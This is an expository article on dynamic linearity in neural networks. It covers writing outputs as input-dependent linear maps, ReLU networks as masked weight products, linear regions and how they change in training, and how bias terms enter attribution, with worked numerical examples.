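# Dynamic linearity in neural networks: writing a prediction as an exact input-dependent linear map

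## What it means for a prediction to equal an input-dependent linear map

Many neural networks have a property called dynamic linearity, which means that the output for an input x equals x multiplied by a matrix that depends on x. In symbols, f(x) = W(x)x. This property matters mainly to interpretability research, the study of why trained networks produce the outputs they do, because the matrix splits the output exactly into one contribution per input feature. It is harder to determine whether those contributions explain anything.

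### From linear models to networks

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, as 3 times its floor area in square metres minus 2 times its age in years. For a 20-year-old flat of 100 square metres, it predicts 260, to which area contributes 300 and age −40. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, say such a model is easy to interpret because its inputs are observable quantities, each weight gives a signed contribution, and the contributions add up. The weight 3 is also the amount by which the predicted price rises for each extra square metre, and it is the same for every flat. When the weights depend on the input, they still determine how much each feature contributes to a prediction, but a weight need not equal the prediction's sensitivity to that feature, and it can differ from one flat to another.

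A neural network is a chain of layers. A layer multiplies its input vector a by a matrix W of trained weights, adds a trained vector b (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ (the activation function) to each resulting number, giving the output φ(Wa + b). One common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without activation functions, a stack of bias-free layers would be equivalent to a single constant matrix, making the network a linear model.

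Each row w of W belongs to one unit, or neuron, whose response before bias and activation is the dot product of w and a. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) write this number as ‖w‖ ‖a‖ cos(w, a), the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures the weight-input alignment. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

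The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, evaluated at x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as feature j changes. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes for one class, before the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually decompose the logit because the linear form holds for logits, not for probabilities. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature can contribute heavily to the winning logit without affecting the probabilities if it contributes equally to all the others.

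Feature attribution is the splitting of one prediction among the features of its input. Dozens of methods do this for networks that have no obvious split of their own, and the methods disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions that its users rarely see. A network that already multiplies its input by a matrix seems to avoid this problem, because the split would come from the computation itself.

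### The definition and the composition rule

The formal definition here follows Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, a paper on networks that process graphs. A function f with parameters θ, taking vectors of length p to vectors of length q, satisfies dynamic linearity if

f(x) = W(x)x,

where the q × p matrix W(x) depends only on x and θ. The matrix W(x) holds the dynamic weights, one row per output.

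Before this definition, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) used the phrase "dynamic linear" in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* to describe their CoDA-Nets, image classifiers whose units compute a new weight vector for every input. They noted that piecewise linear networks, including ReLU networks, share this property. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote the same form three years earlier but didn't name it.

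What makes the definition useful for deep networks is that it survives stacking. Let f₁(x) = W₁(x)x and f₂(a) = W₂(a)a, and feed the output of the first into the second, so that a = f₁(x). Then

f₂(f₁(x)) = W₂(a)a = W₂(a)W₁(x)x.

The product W₂(a)W₁(x) depends on nothing but x and the parameters, because a itself depends on nothing else. So the composite is again dynamically linear. Repeating the step for L layers gives

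W(x) = W_L(a_L) ⋯ W₂(a₂)W₁(a₁),

with a₁ = x and a_k the input that reaches layer k. The last layer stands on the left. To form the product one first has to run the network on x, since each matrix depends on the vector that arrives at its layer.

Adding input-dependent linear maps, like chaining them, gives another input-dependent linear map. If f(x) = W(x)x and g(x) = V(x)x, then their sum has the matrix W(x) + V(x). A skip connection, which adds a block's input back to its output, therefore turns the block's matrix V(x) into I + V(x), where I is the identity matrix. The argument also applies between any two layers, so a hidden unit's response can be split into input contributions just as a logit can.

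The contribution map for output i is the entry-by-entry product of row i of W(x) and x, so feature j receives W(x)ᵢⱼxⱼ. The entries add up to exactly fᵢ(x), a property called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, has a more general version, in which the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline, such as a black image. A dynamically linear function is zero at the zero input, so the two versions agree when the baseline is zero.

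A feature whose value is zero contributes zero to the prediction, whatever its weight. If an image encodes black as 0, every black pixel is assigned a contribution of zero, even where the darkness determines the class. For handwritten digits, Groß and colleagues supply 1 − s alongside each brightness s, so dark regions also have a nonzero value.

### Why the equation alone explains nothing

Take any function at all with f(0) = 0, and for nonzero x set

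W(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖².

Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², multiplying the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² by x gives f(x), as the definition requires. At x = 0, any matrix works, provided f(0) = 0. The matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, in this case x. The contribution of feature j to output i is fᵢ(x)xⱼ²/‖x‖², so each output is divided among the features in proportion to their squared values. For a given input, the matrix depends on the network only through its output. If two classifiers give a photograph the same score for "dog", one by detecting the dog and the other by detecting the lawn, their rank-one maps for that score are identical.

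The rank-one map even passes tests that sound demanding. It is complete, and wherever the output is nonzero, its rows have a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 with the input, the strongest possible alignment. Neither property can show that a matrix explains the prediction unless one also knows where the matrix came from.

Control engineers worked with this matrix long before interpretability researchers did. They write the motion of a nonlinear system as a matrix times its state so they can reuse methods built for linear systems. Liang and Lin (2013), in *Analysis of SDC matrices for successfully implementing the SDRE scheme*, observe that among all matrices A with Ax = f, the rank-one matrix has the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The equation determines only the part of each row that lies along x. Adding a part at right angles to x lengthens the row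 without changing the product, so the shortest row has no such part.

Given one valid matrix A₀(x), all the others have the form A₀(x) + Z(x), where Z(x)x = 0 (Saluzzi, 2025, *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control*). For n features, each row has n − 1 free parameters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the row for a single class logit has 150,527 free parameters.

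Even when two matrices give the same output, the choice between them matters if someone uses the matrix for something else. Saluzzi describes the motion of one oscillator exactly with two different matrices and derives a controller from each by the same method, but only the first controller is optimal.

A matrix can also be read as an explanation, but *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. In the models it studies, a network generates new weights and a new intercept for a linear formula for every input. If the true rule is y = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (2, 4), then y = 14. The weights (1, 3) give 14, but so do the weights (7, 0), which credit the first feature with the whole prediction. The original design penalised the sum of the absolute weights to encourage short explanations,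 but here that penalty favours the wrong weights. Of all weight pairs that produce 14 at this input, (0, 3.5) has the smallest sum, and it credits the second feature with the whole prediction.

Training can produce such solutions. In a synthetic test by Hammer and colleagues, the true local effects of two features at one data point were 0.667 and 0.905. The trained network's weights there were −0.005 and 0.009, and the intercept, which also varies with the input, accounted for nearly the whole prediction. The network's mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, compared with 0.0100 for the true model, so its accuracy did not reveal that the weights failed to explain the predictions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already concluded in 2018 that, with unrestricted coefficients, this form is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

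### Which matrix, and on what grounds

We therefore need a reason to prefer one W(x) over another. For example, the product of two features, f(x) = x₁x₂, has more than one possible W(x). At the input (2, 4), its output is 8.

| How the row is obtained | Row | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat x₁ as a fixed factor | (0, 2) | 0 and 8 | 8 |
| Treat x₂ as a fixed factor | (4, 0) | 8 and 0 | 8 |
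| Average the Jacobian along the line from 0 to x | (2, 1) | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| Rank-one map | (0.8, 1.6) | 1.6 and 6.4 | 8 |
| Jacobian at x | (4, 2) | 8 and 8 | 16 |

The averaged Jacobian is a valid W(x) for any smooth function with f(0) = 0, because adding up the changes along the line from 0 to x gives f(x). It gives the same contributions as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, so that method also amounts to a choice of W(x), even though users normally apply it to a network after training.

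The Jacobian at x has the clearest meaning of all the rows, but here it fails completeness by a factor of two. It satisfies completeness when scaling the input by any positive t scales the output by the same factor, so that f(tx) = tf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives J(x)x = f(x). ReLU networks without biases meet this condition. For them, the Jacobian equals the dynamic weights, and the composition rule becomes the chain rule. Anyone who accepts derivatives as meaningful then has a reason to prefer this matrix to the others.

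The other ground is the route the computation took. If a network computes x₁ as a factor and uses it to scale x₂, then holding the factor at its current value gives (0, 2), and one can defend that row as a record of which input scaled the other. But a second network might compute the same function by scaling x₁ by x₂, and its row would be (4, 0). Sarpong and Commey list, as a standard requirement on attribution methods, that functionally equivalent models should receive identical attributions, and a map based on the route breaks this requirement. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to know how this network reached its answer may well want different implementations to get different explanations.

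### Exact at a point, exact on a neighbourhood

All the complete maps in the table are exact at (2, 4), but none stays exact for all nearby inputs if the matrix is held fixed. For example, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the true output from 8 to 8.4, but the row (0, 2) still gives 8. With that row, the first feature's contribution is zero, even though the output's sensitivity to it is 4.

A map is exact at a point x if f(x) = W(x)x. It is exact on a neighbourhood of x if the same matrix also gives the output for all sufficiently close inputs x′, so that f(x′) = W(x)x′. Only the Jacobian can satisfy this stronger condition, because differentiating both sides with respect to x′ and evaluating at x′ = x gives J(x) = W(x). The rank-one map and the many others like it are exact only at x itself.

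ReLU networks generally satisfy the stronger claim, up to a constant vector if they have biases. As *SpecXAI* (2023) explains, inputs that switch the same units on and off share one affine map (a matrix product plus a constant), and differentiating the network at any one of them gives the map's matrix. Language models generally do not satisfy the stronger claim. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) differentiated several open-weight models while holding their internal scaling factors at their current values. Multiplying the resulting matrix, called the detached Jacobian, by the input reproduced the models' output vectors with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The detached Jacobian is this accurate only at the input where it was computed. The ordinary Jacobian of the same models describes how the output responds to small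 changes in the input, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output.

A compromise between the two claims is to train the network so that its matrix stays approximately valid near the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the gap between the generated coefficients and the derivative of the output. Hammer and colleagues instead create artificial points between neighbouring data points and penalise the squared error when one input's weights are applied there. They avoid the derivative partly because it adds a lot of computation to training and partly because a flexible network's derivative can fluctuate over tiny distances. In their synthetic test, the weights became 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true 0.667 and 0.905, while the prediction error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118.

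## How a ReLU network reduces to one matrix for each input

For a ReLU network without biases, the competing criteria for choosing W(x) all give the same matrix. It is the product of the network's weight matrices with some of their rows set to zero, and it is also the Jacobian.

### Each ReLU as a switch

A unit's pre-activation z is the number it computes before it applies its activation function. The ReLU returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In both cases it multiplies z by a gate, which is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. Put the gates of a layer on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else. Then, for a layer with weight matrix W and input a,

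ReLU(Wa) = DWa.

Multiplying by D keeps the rows of W that belong to units that are on and turns the other rows into zeros.

Now take L layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and a ReLU after every layer except the last. The gates of layer l depend on the network's input, so we write them as D_l(x). The first layer outputs D₁(x)W₁x, the second outputs D₂(x)W₂D₁(x)W₁x, and the whole network computes

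f(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x)W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x)W₁x.

W(x) is the product of all the matrices to the left of the final x. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, calls this product the effective weight matrix. It follows from the composition rule, with D_l(x)W_l as the matrix of each hidden layer. The trained weights are the same for every input, so x affects the product only through the zeros and ones in each D_l(x).

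Multiplying out the matrices shows that the entry W(x)ᵢⱼ is a sum over all routes through the network from feature j to output i. A route contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise.

### Why this matrix is the Jacobian

The ReLU has slope 1 at positive pre-activations and slope 0 at negative ones, so its derivative equals its gate. The Jacobian of one hidden layer is therefore DW, and the chain rule multiplies the layers' Jacobians in the same order as the formula above. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough change in x does not change any of their signs. The gates are therefore constant near x, so their dependence on x adds nothing to the Jacobian.

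Another proof uses only the way the network responds to scaling. For any k greater than 0, ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z), and a weight matrix also turns ka into k times its output for a. A factor k in the input therefore passes through every layer, and

f(kx) = kf(x) for k > 0.

This property, called positive homogeneity, implies J(x)x = f(x), as the previous section showed. The proof does not depend on gates, so it applies to any differentiable function that scales in this way. It shows that the Jacobian is a valid W(x), but the chain rule is still needed to show that the Jacobian equals the product of masked layers.

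Scaling the input by a positive factor k leaves the sign of every pre-activation unchanged, so W(kx) = W(x). Doubling every pixel value in an image therefore doubles all the contributions and logits. The softmax then gives the predicted class a higher probability, even though the contributions keep their proportions.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the Jacobian is also constant along the line from 0 to x, so averaging it along that line, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline, doesn't change it. The Jacobian and the averaged Jacobian therefore always give the same contributions, whereas they gave different ones for the product x₁x₂ in the previous section.

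### A network with three hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, all without biases.

| Hidden unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Output weight | Pre-activation at (2, 1) | Pre-activation at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |

At (2, 1), units A and B are on, and the output is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Adding up their weight rows, each multiplied by its output weight, gives

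W(x) = 2(1, −1) + 1(1, 1) = (3, −1).

The contributions are 6 and −1. At (1, 2), units B and C are on, the output is 1·3 + 3·1 = 6, and

W(x) = 1(1, 1) + 3(−1, 1) = (−2, 4),

with contributions −2 and 8. The first feature supports the output at one input and counts against it at the other, although the trained weights haven't changed.

Units A and C switch between active and inactive on the line x₁ = x₂. At a point (t, t) on this line, the row (3, −1) gives 3t − t = 2t, and the row (−2, 4) gives −2t + 4t = 2t. The two rows differ by (5, −5), which is perpendicular to the line, so the output is continuous there even though the matrix jumps.

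Exactly on the line, the pre-activations of A and C are zero and the ReLU has no derivative. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, set the gate to 1 here and note that the choice is arbitrary. Ye sets it to 0. At (1, 1), a gate of 1 gives the row (0, 2) and a gate of 0 gives (1, 1). Both produce the correct output of 2, but they divide it differently between the two inputs, and neither row is exact for every nearby input.

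An input rarely lands on such a line by chance. But in a bias-free network, a unit's input is also exactly zero when everything feeding the unit is zero, as in a black patch of an image. In that case, the choice of gate can change the matrix but not the contributions, because every path to the unit starts at a pixel with value zero or passes through a unit that is off.

### Other layers that fit the formula

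The gates need not be 0 and 1. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small fixed slope, say 0.01, so 0.01 replaces 0 on the diagonal of D and both proofs still hold. They require each straight piece of the activation function to pass through the origin when extended. A function that caps its output at 6 breaks this condition, because for inputs above 6 it has slope 0 but returns 6. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for all such functions, which carries the extra constants through the layers together with the biases.

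Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small group. For a given input, this is the same as multiplying by a matrix whose rows each have a 1 in the column of the group's largest value and 0 elsewhere. Average pooling and convolution are linear, so each uses the same matrix for every input. A convolution slides one small set of weights across an image, so its matrix has a row for every output position, and each row contains the same weights in shifted columns.

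Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for graph convolutional networks, in which each node of a graph combines its own values with those of its neighbours. Each layer multiplies the table of node values by one matrix from the left and another from the right. If we write the table as one long vector, the two multiplications become multiplication by one larger matrix, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Convolutional and recurrent networks are special cases.

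If a ReLU follows a skip connection, as in many image classifiers, the block's matrix I + V(x) becomes D(x)(I + V(x)). Lee and Jaakkola use a more general design in which every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers.

The reduction fails when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers together, as long short-term memory networks do. Villani and McBurney show that the output on each region is then a higher-order function of the input, not a linear one. In the simplest bias-free case, doubling the input quadruples the output, and J(x)x is twice the output, as it was for x₁x₂.

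### Activation patterns and linear regions

The matrix W(x) depends on the input only through the activation pattern, which is the list of units that are on and off. All inputs with the same pattern therefore have the same matrix. A first-layer unit with weight row w is on where w·x > 0, which is one side of a flat boundary through input space. Once we fix the first layer's pattern, the second layer's pre-activations are also linear in x, so each of its units has a flat boundary too. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the inputs that share a full pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex polytope. Because this region is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its inputs, so any blend of the two also has the same matrix.

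In a bias-free network, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, because scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change its pattern. The three-unit network has four regions, the two above and two more where x₁ + x₂ is negative and unit B is off. The rows for these two are (2, −2) and (−3, 3). Three units have eight conceivable patterns, but A and C are never on together because their weight rows point in opposite directions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes unreachable patterns as a general phenomenon and one reason the number of regions grows more slowly than the number of conceivable patterns.

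*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a deeper example, in which a second layer subdivides the regions of the first. The network has two inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and four in its second, which has biases. The first layer divides the plane into quadrants. In the quadrant where both first-layer units are on, the boundaries of the four second-layer units all cross one another and make 11 regions. In each of the two quadrants where only one is on, the second-layer pre-activations depend on a single number, so the four boundaries run parallel and make five regions. Where both are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so the output is constant and the quadrant is a single region. The total is 22 regions, out of 64 conceivable on/off patterns of the six units.

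Sudjianto and colleagues prove that on the region with pattern P the network equals a local linear model,

f(x) = W_P x + b_P,

where W_P is the masked product and b_P is a constant that collects the effects of the biases and vanishes without them. To extract the model, one reads the pattern off the network and multiplies the matrices. No fitting is involved, unlike in LIME, a popular method that approximates a network around one input by fitting a simple model to its outputs on altered copies of that input.

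Chu and colleagues had already published a closed-form method of this kind, OpenBox, in 2018. They called the pattern a configuration of the hidden neurons and included the inequalities that bound the polytope in the explanation. A user can see from the row of weights how the features add up inside the region, and from the inequalities what made the input belong there.

Also in 2018, Balestriero and Baraniuk described the same structure in terms of splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces that join without gaps. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, write it as

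f(x) = Σ_ω (A_ω x + b_ω) 1[x ∈ ω],

where the sum runs over all regions ω, and the last factor is 1 if x lies in ω and 0 otherwise. Only one term survives for any given input. Without biases, its matrix A_ω is W(x). The formula presents the network as a table of affine maps from which the input selects one. The masked product adds that the entries of the table are closely related, since the network builds all of them from the same weights. Humayun and colleagues note that between neighbouring regions only one unit changes its state. The three-unit network is an exception, because A and C share a boundary.

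*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) points out that definitions of a linear region vary. Some researchers count activation patterns, and others count the largest connected sets on which the output is one affine function. The second count can be smaller because turning a unit on or off changes the pattern but not the map when all paths from that unit to the output are blocked.

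### Computing the matrix

Nobody has to build the matrices D_l(x) or multiply large matrices together. To obtain row i of W(x):

1. Run the network on x and store which units are on and which values max pooling selected.
2. Start from row i of the last weight matrix, W_L.
3. Set the entries for units that are off to zero, multiply the row by the weight matrix of the layer below, and repeat until the input.
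4. Multiply the resulting row entry by entry with x to get the contribution map.

Steps 2 and 3 are backpropagation, which standard software uses to compute gradients, so both steps can be done by computing the gradient of output i with respect to the input. To test the result, one can check that the contributions add up to the output, apart from rounding error. If they don't, the network probably has biases or a layer that doesn't fit the formula.

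Computing one row of the matrix takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which need about the same number of multiplications. The full matrix needs a backward pass for every output. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input values, the matrix has about 150 million entries and takes up roughly 600 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Usually a few rows are enough. To explain why a network scored one class higher than another, we can run a single backward pass from the difference between their logits. This gives the difference between their rows, and anything that adds equally to both logits cancels.

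Finding a row for every hidden unit as well takes more computation. Lee and Jaakkola needed these rows for networks with one unit in each of M layers, where every layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones. Running a separate backward pass for each unit takes on the order of M³ steps. They instead computed the gradients during the forward pass and reused those of earlier units, which takes on the order of M² steps.

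Villani and McBurney also use the local model to compute Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features can be added to a baseline input. If every mixture of the input and the baseline lies in the same region, this value is the feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. With a zero baseline, that equals the feature's contribution. But the condition can fail even in the three-unit example, where f(2, 0) = 6, f(0, 1) = 4 and f(2, 1) = 5. At (2, 1), the first feature adds 6 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The second feature's is 1.5. The contribution map gives 6 and −1 because it keeps the gates of (2, 1) fixed, even though removing the first feature moves the input to a region with different gates.

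### How many regions there are

The number of regions is the number of different local models that a network can apply. In 2014, Montúfar and colleagues showed that the maximum can grow exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width, which offered one explanation for the success of deep networks. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick found that typical networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. Patel and Montúfar (2025) summarise that result in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, where they write that under reasonable conditions, the expected number of regions for random parameters is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension.

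The gap between the possible and typical number of linear pieces is easiest to see along a straight line through input space. A first-layer unit's pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once, and n₁ units divide the line into at most n₁ + 1 pieces. Within each piece, every second-layer unit can cross zero at most once. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the line therefore has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯ pieces, with one factor per hidden layer. For five layers of 32 units, this bound is about 39 million. According to Hanin and Rolnick's results, however, the average number at initialisation grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, which is only 160 here. Qi and colleagues also counted the pieces exactly in trained networks, and the counts were far below the bound.

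Even the typical number of local models is too large to list for realistic inputs. The count has the input dimension as its exponent, and Sattelberg and colleagues point out that image classifiers often have more than 1,000 input dimensions. In practice, researchers extract the local models only for the inputs they have.

Sudjianto and colleagues did this for training data and found that oversized networks often had regions with just one training example, or with examples of only one class. They consider this a critical problem. The local model in such a region still matches the network exactly, but hardly any data supports its coefficients. To fix this, they merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, which gives a simpler model that no longer reproduces the original network exactly.

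A high region count can also exaggerate how nonlinear a network is, because two images in different regions may have almost the same matrix. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* cites a 2022 analysis by Gamba and colleagues, which found that many nearby regions of trained networks have similar affine maps. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the local maps of their networks and preserved much of the accuracy.

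### How regions change during training

Training can increase or reduce the number of regions, depending on the task. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label, and then counted every region that intersected the square. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training points | Before training | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
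|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 41 |

When the labels were random, networks trained on few points developed more regions as they fitted the labels. With 10,000 points, nearly all the regions disappeared, and the networks failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. Having few regions therefore doesn't show that a network has found a simple solution, though random labels are an extreme case because they contain no pattern to learn.

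The training objective also affects the number of linear regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same network with and without labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions on a plane through three of the images. The classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88.0%. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, produced 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 83.5%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the gap in regions was wider, with 78,178 against 8,080, and the accuracies were 80.1% and 75.7%.

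Totals like these don't show where the boundaries lie. The boundaries near an image matter most for explaining it, because they limit how much the image can change before its matrix does. Humayun and colleagues measure the density of boundaries near an input, which they call local complexity. They place a small frame of points around the input, with a radius of 0.005 in most experiments, and count the units in each layer whose pre-activation is positive at some of these points and negative at others.

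Humayun and colleagues tracked this count in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with skip connections. It typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. In the last phase, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, this phase began after about 10,000 training steps. Around the same time, the network started to correctly classify adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations designed to cause errors. They say they don't know why the boundaries move so late. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) also describes a long second phase, after the training error has reached zero, in which the boundaries continue to move away from the training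 examples.

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity in a way that lets them prove theorems about it. They add a little random noise to every bias, compute the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around a point, and average the result over the data. A unit adds most where its pre-activation is close to the switching point and changes steeply with the input. They relate local complexity to the average length of the network's gradient, which for a bias-free network with one output is the single row of W(x). Low local complexity therefore keeps these rows short on average, up to constants that depend on the network. In their MNIST experiment, both quantities fell late in training as robustness to adversarial examples rose. They caution that the constants can also change during training, so the theorem may not fully explain why both fell.

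Local complexity doesn't always decline late in training. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's pre-activation using its mean and spread over the current batch of training examples. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network, more boundaries remained near the data and the late gain in robustness didn't appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, local complexity rose throughout training.

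Qi and colleagues explain that, during training, batch normalisation positions each unit's boundary relative to the centre of the batch, whatever the unit's original bias. In their experiments on three image collections, more boundaries crossed small windows around the data when the network used batch normalisation. The matrices of such a network may therefore hold for smaller neighbourhoods than the experiments without batch normalisation suggest.

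These studies all track the boundaries between the matrices, but Ye tracked the matrices themselves, using a bias-free network with three layers and a linear classifier on top. At intervals during training on MNIST, Ye computed W(x) for the three layers on the same 1,000 test images. Ye then flattened each matrix into a vector and plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Ye expected the matrices for images of the same class to become more alike and those for different classes to become less alike.

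The plots fit this expectation. Before training, the matrices for the digits 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together, while 0 and 6 were already partly separate. After training, most digits had compact clusters of their own. The digit 1 was split into several groups both before and after training, which Ye attributes to different ways of writing it.

However, these plots are the only evidence. Ye reports no distances within or between classes, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the plots can't show how much the matrices converged. Similar images also tend to switch on similar units, even in an untrained network, so some of the clustering may reflect the similarity of the images rather than the effect of training. A plot of the raw pixels would have helped to separate the two.

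## What bias terms add, and how they are accounted for

Most ReLU networks in use have bias terms, which add a constant to the matrix product on each linear region:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x).

The vector b(x) is the bias remainder, the part of the output that contribution maps leave out. A complete account of the output must therefore include b(x), unless the network was trained without biases.

### Carrying the biases forward

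With biases, hidden layer l outputs h_l = D_l(x)(W_l h_{l−1} + b_l), where h₀ = x. When we substitute each layer into the next, the matrices above a layer multiply its bias along with everything else it outputs. The terms that contain x add up to W(x)x, with the same masked product as before. The other terms are

b(x) = b_L + Σ_{l=1}^{L−1} W_L D_{L−1}(x)W_{L−1} ⋯ W_{l+1}D_l(x)b_l.

Each unit's bias reaches the output through the paths that start at that unit and pass only through active units. If the unit itself is inactive, its bias adds nothing.

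If unit A of the three-unit network has a bias of 1, its pre-activation at (2, 1) rises from 1 to 2 and the output rises from 5 to 7. The gates don't change, so W(x) is still (3, −1) and W(x)x is still 5. The remainder, b(x), is 2, which is the bias times the unit's output weight. At (1, 3), unit A is off, the output is 10 and b(x) is 0. The biases are constants, but b(x) varies with the input because the gates do.

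The remainder can differ from the amount the output would lose without the biases. At (1, 1.5), all three units are on and the output is 5, with 3 from W(x)x and 2 from the remainder. Without the bias, unit A would be off and the output would be 4, so removing the bias lowers the output by only 1. The bias adds 2 directly, but it also turns on unit A, through which the input adds −1.

Biases also break the scaling rule. At (0.2, 0.1), a tenth of the original input, W(x)x falls to 0.5 but the remainder is still 2, so the bias accounts for 80% of the output. Dimming an image can increase the bias's share in the same way.

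### The full-gradient identity

In ReLU networks, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, split the output exactly between the inputs and the biases:

f(x; b) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b.

Here f is a single output and b lists every bias in the network. The first term is the sum of the contribution map, and the second is the bias remainder. The identity follows if we treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, so the rule J(x)x = f(x) from the previous section applies to the ordinary and extra inputs together.

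One backward pass gives both gradients. In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to unit A's bias is 2, and multiplying it by the bias of 1 gives the missing 2. Subtracting W(x)x from the output also gives the total, but it doesn't show which biases it comes from. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) writes out the derivative for every layer and confirms the identity numerically, with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

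### Why one number per feature is not enough

Full-gradients assign a number to every bias as well as every feature. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with only one number per feature can't, in general, meet two requirements that full-gradients meet together. The map should be constant on each linear region, because the network applies the same affine function throughout the region. It should also be complete, in the broad sense that some fixed formula recovers the output from the map and the input.

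With D features, the affine function on a region has D weights and one intercept. A map that is constant on the region can depend only on these D + 1 parameters, but it has only D entries. If the map varies continuously with the parameters, two different affine functions must therefore share the same map. (Without continuity, the intercept could be encoded in the distant decimal places of a weight.) The two functions' outputs differ somewhere in the region, so no formula can recover both from the same map and input. Without biases, the intercept is zero, so D numbers suffice, and the row of W(x) meets both requirements.

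Integrated Gradients gives up constancy on regions. For an input x and a baseline x′, it assigns feature i

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's change from the baseline by the average derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For the three-unit network with its bias, the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, unit A is on for the first half of the line, where the row is (0, 2), and off for the second half, where the row is (−2, 4). The average row is (−1, 3), so the attributions are −1 and 9. They add up to 8, which is the network's output of 10 at the input minus its output of 2 at the baseline. The contribution map at the same input is −2 and 12.

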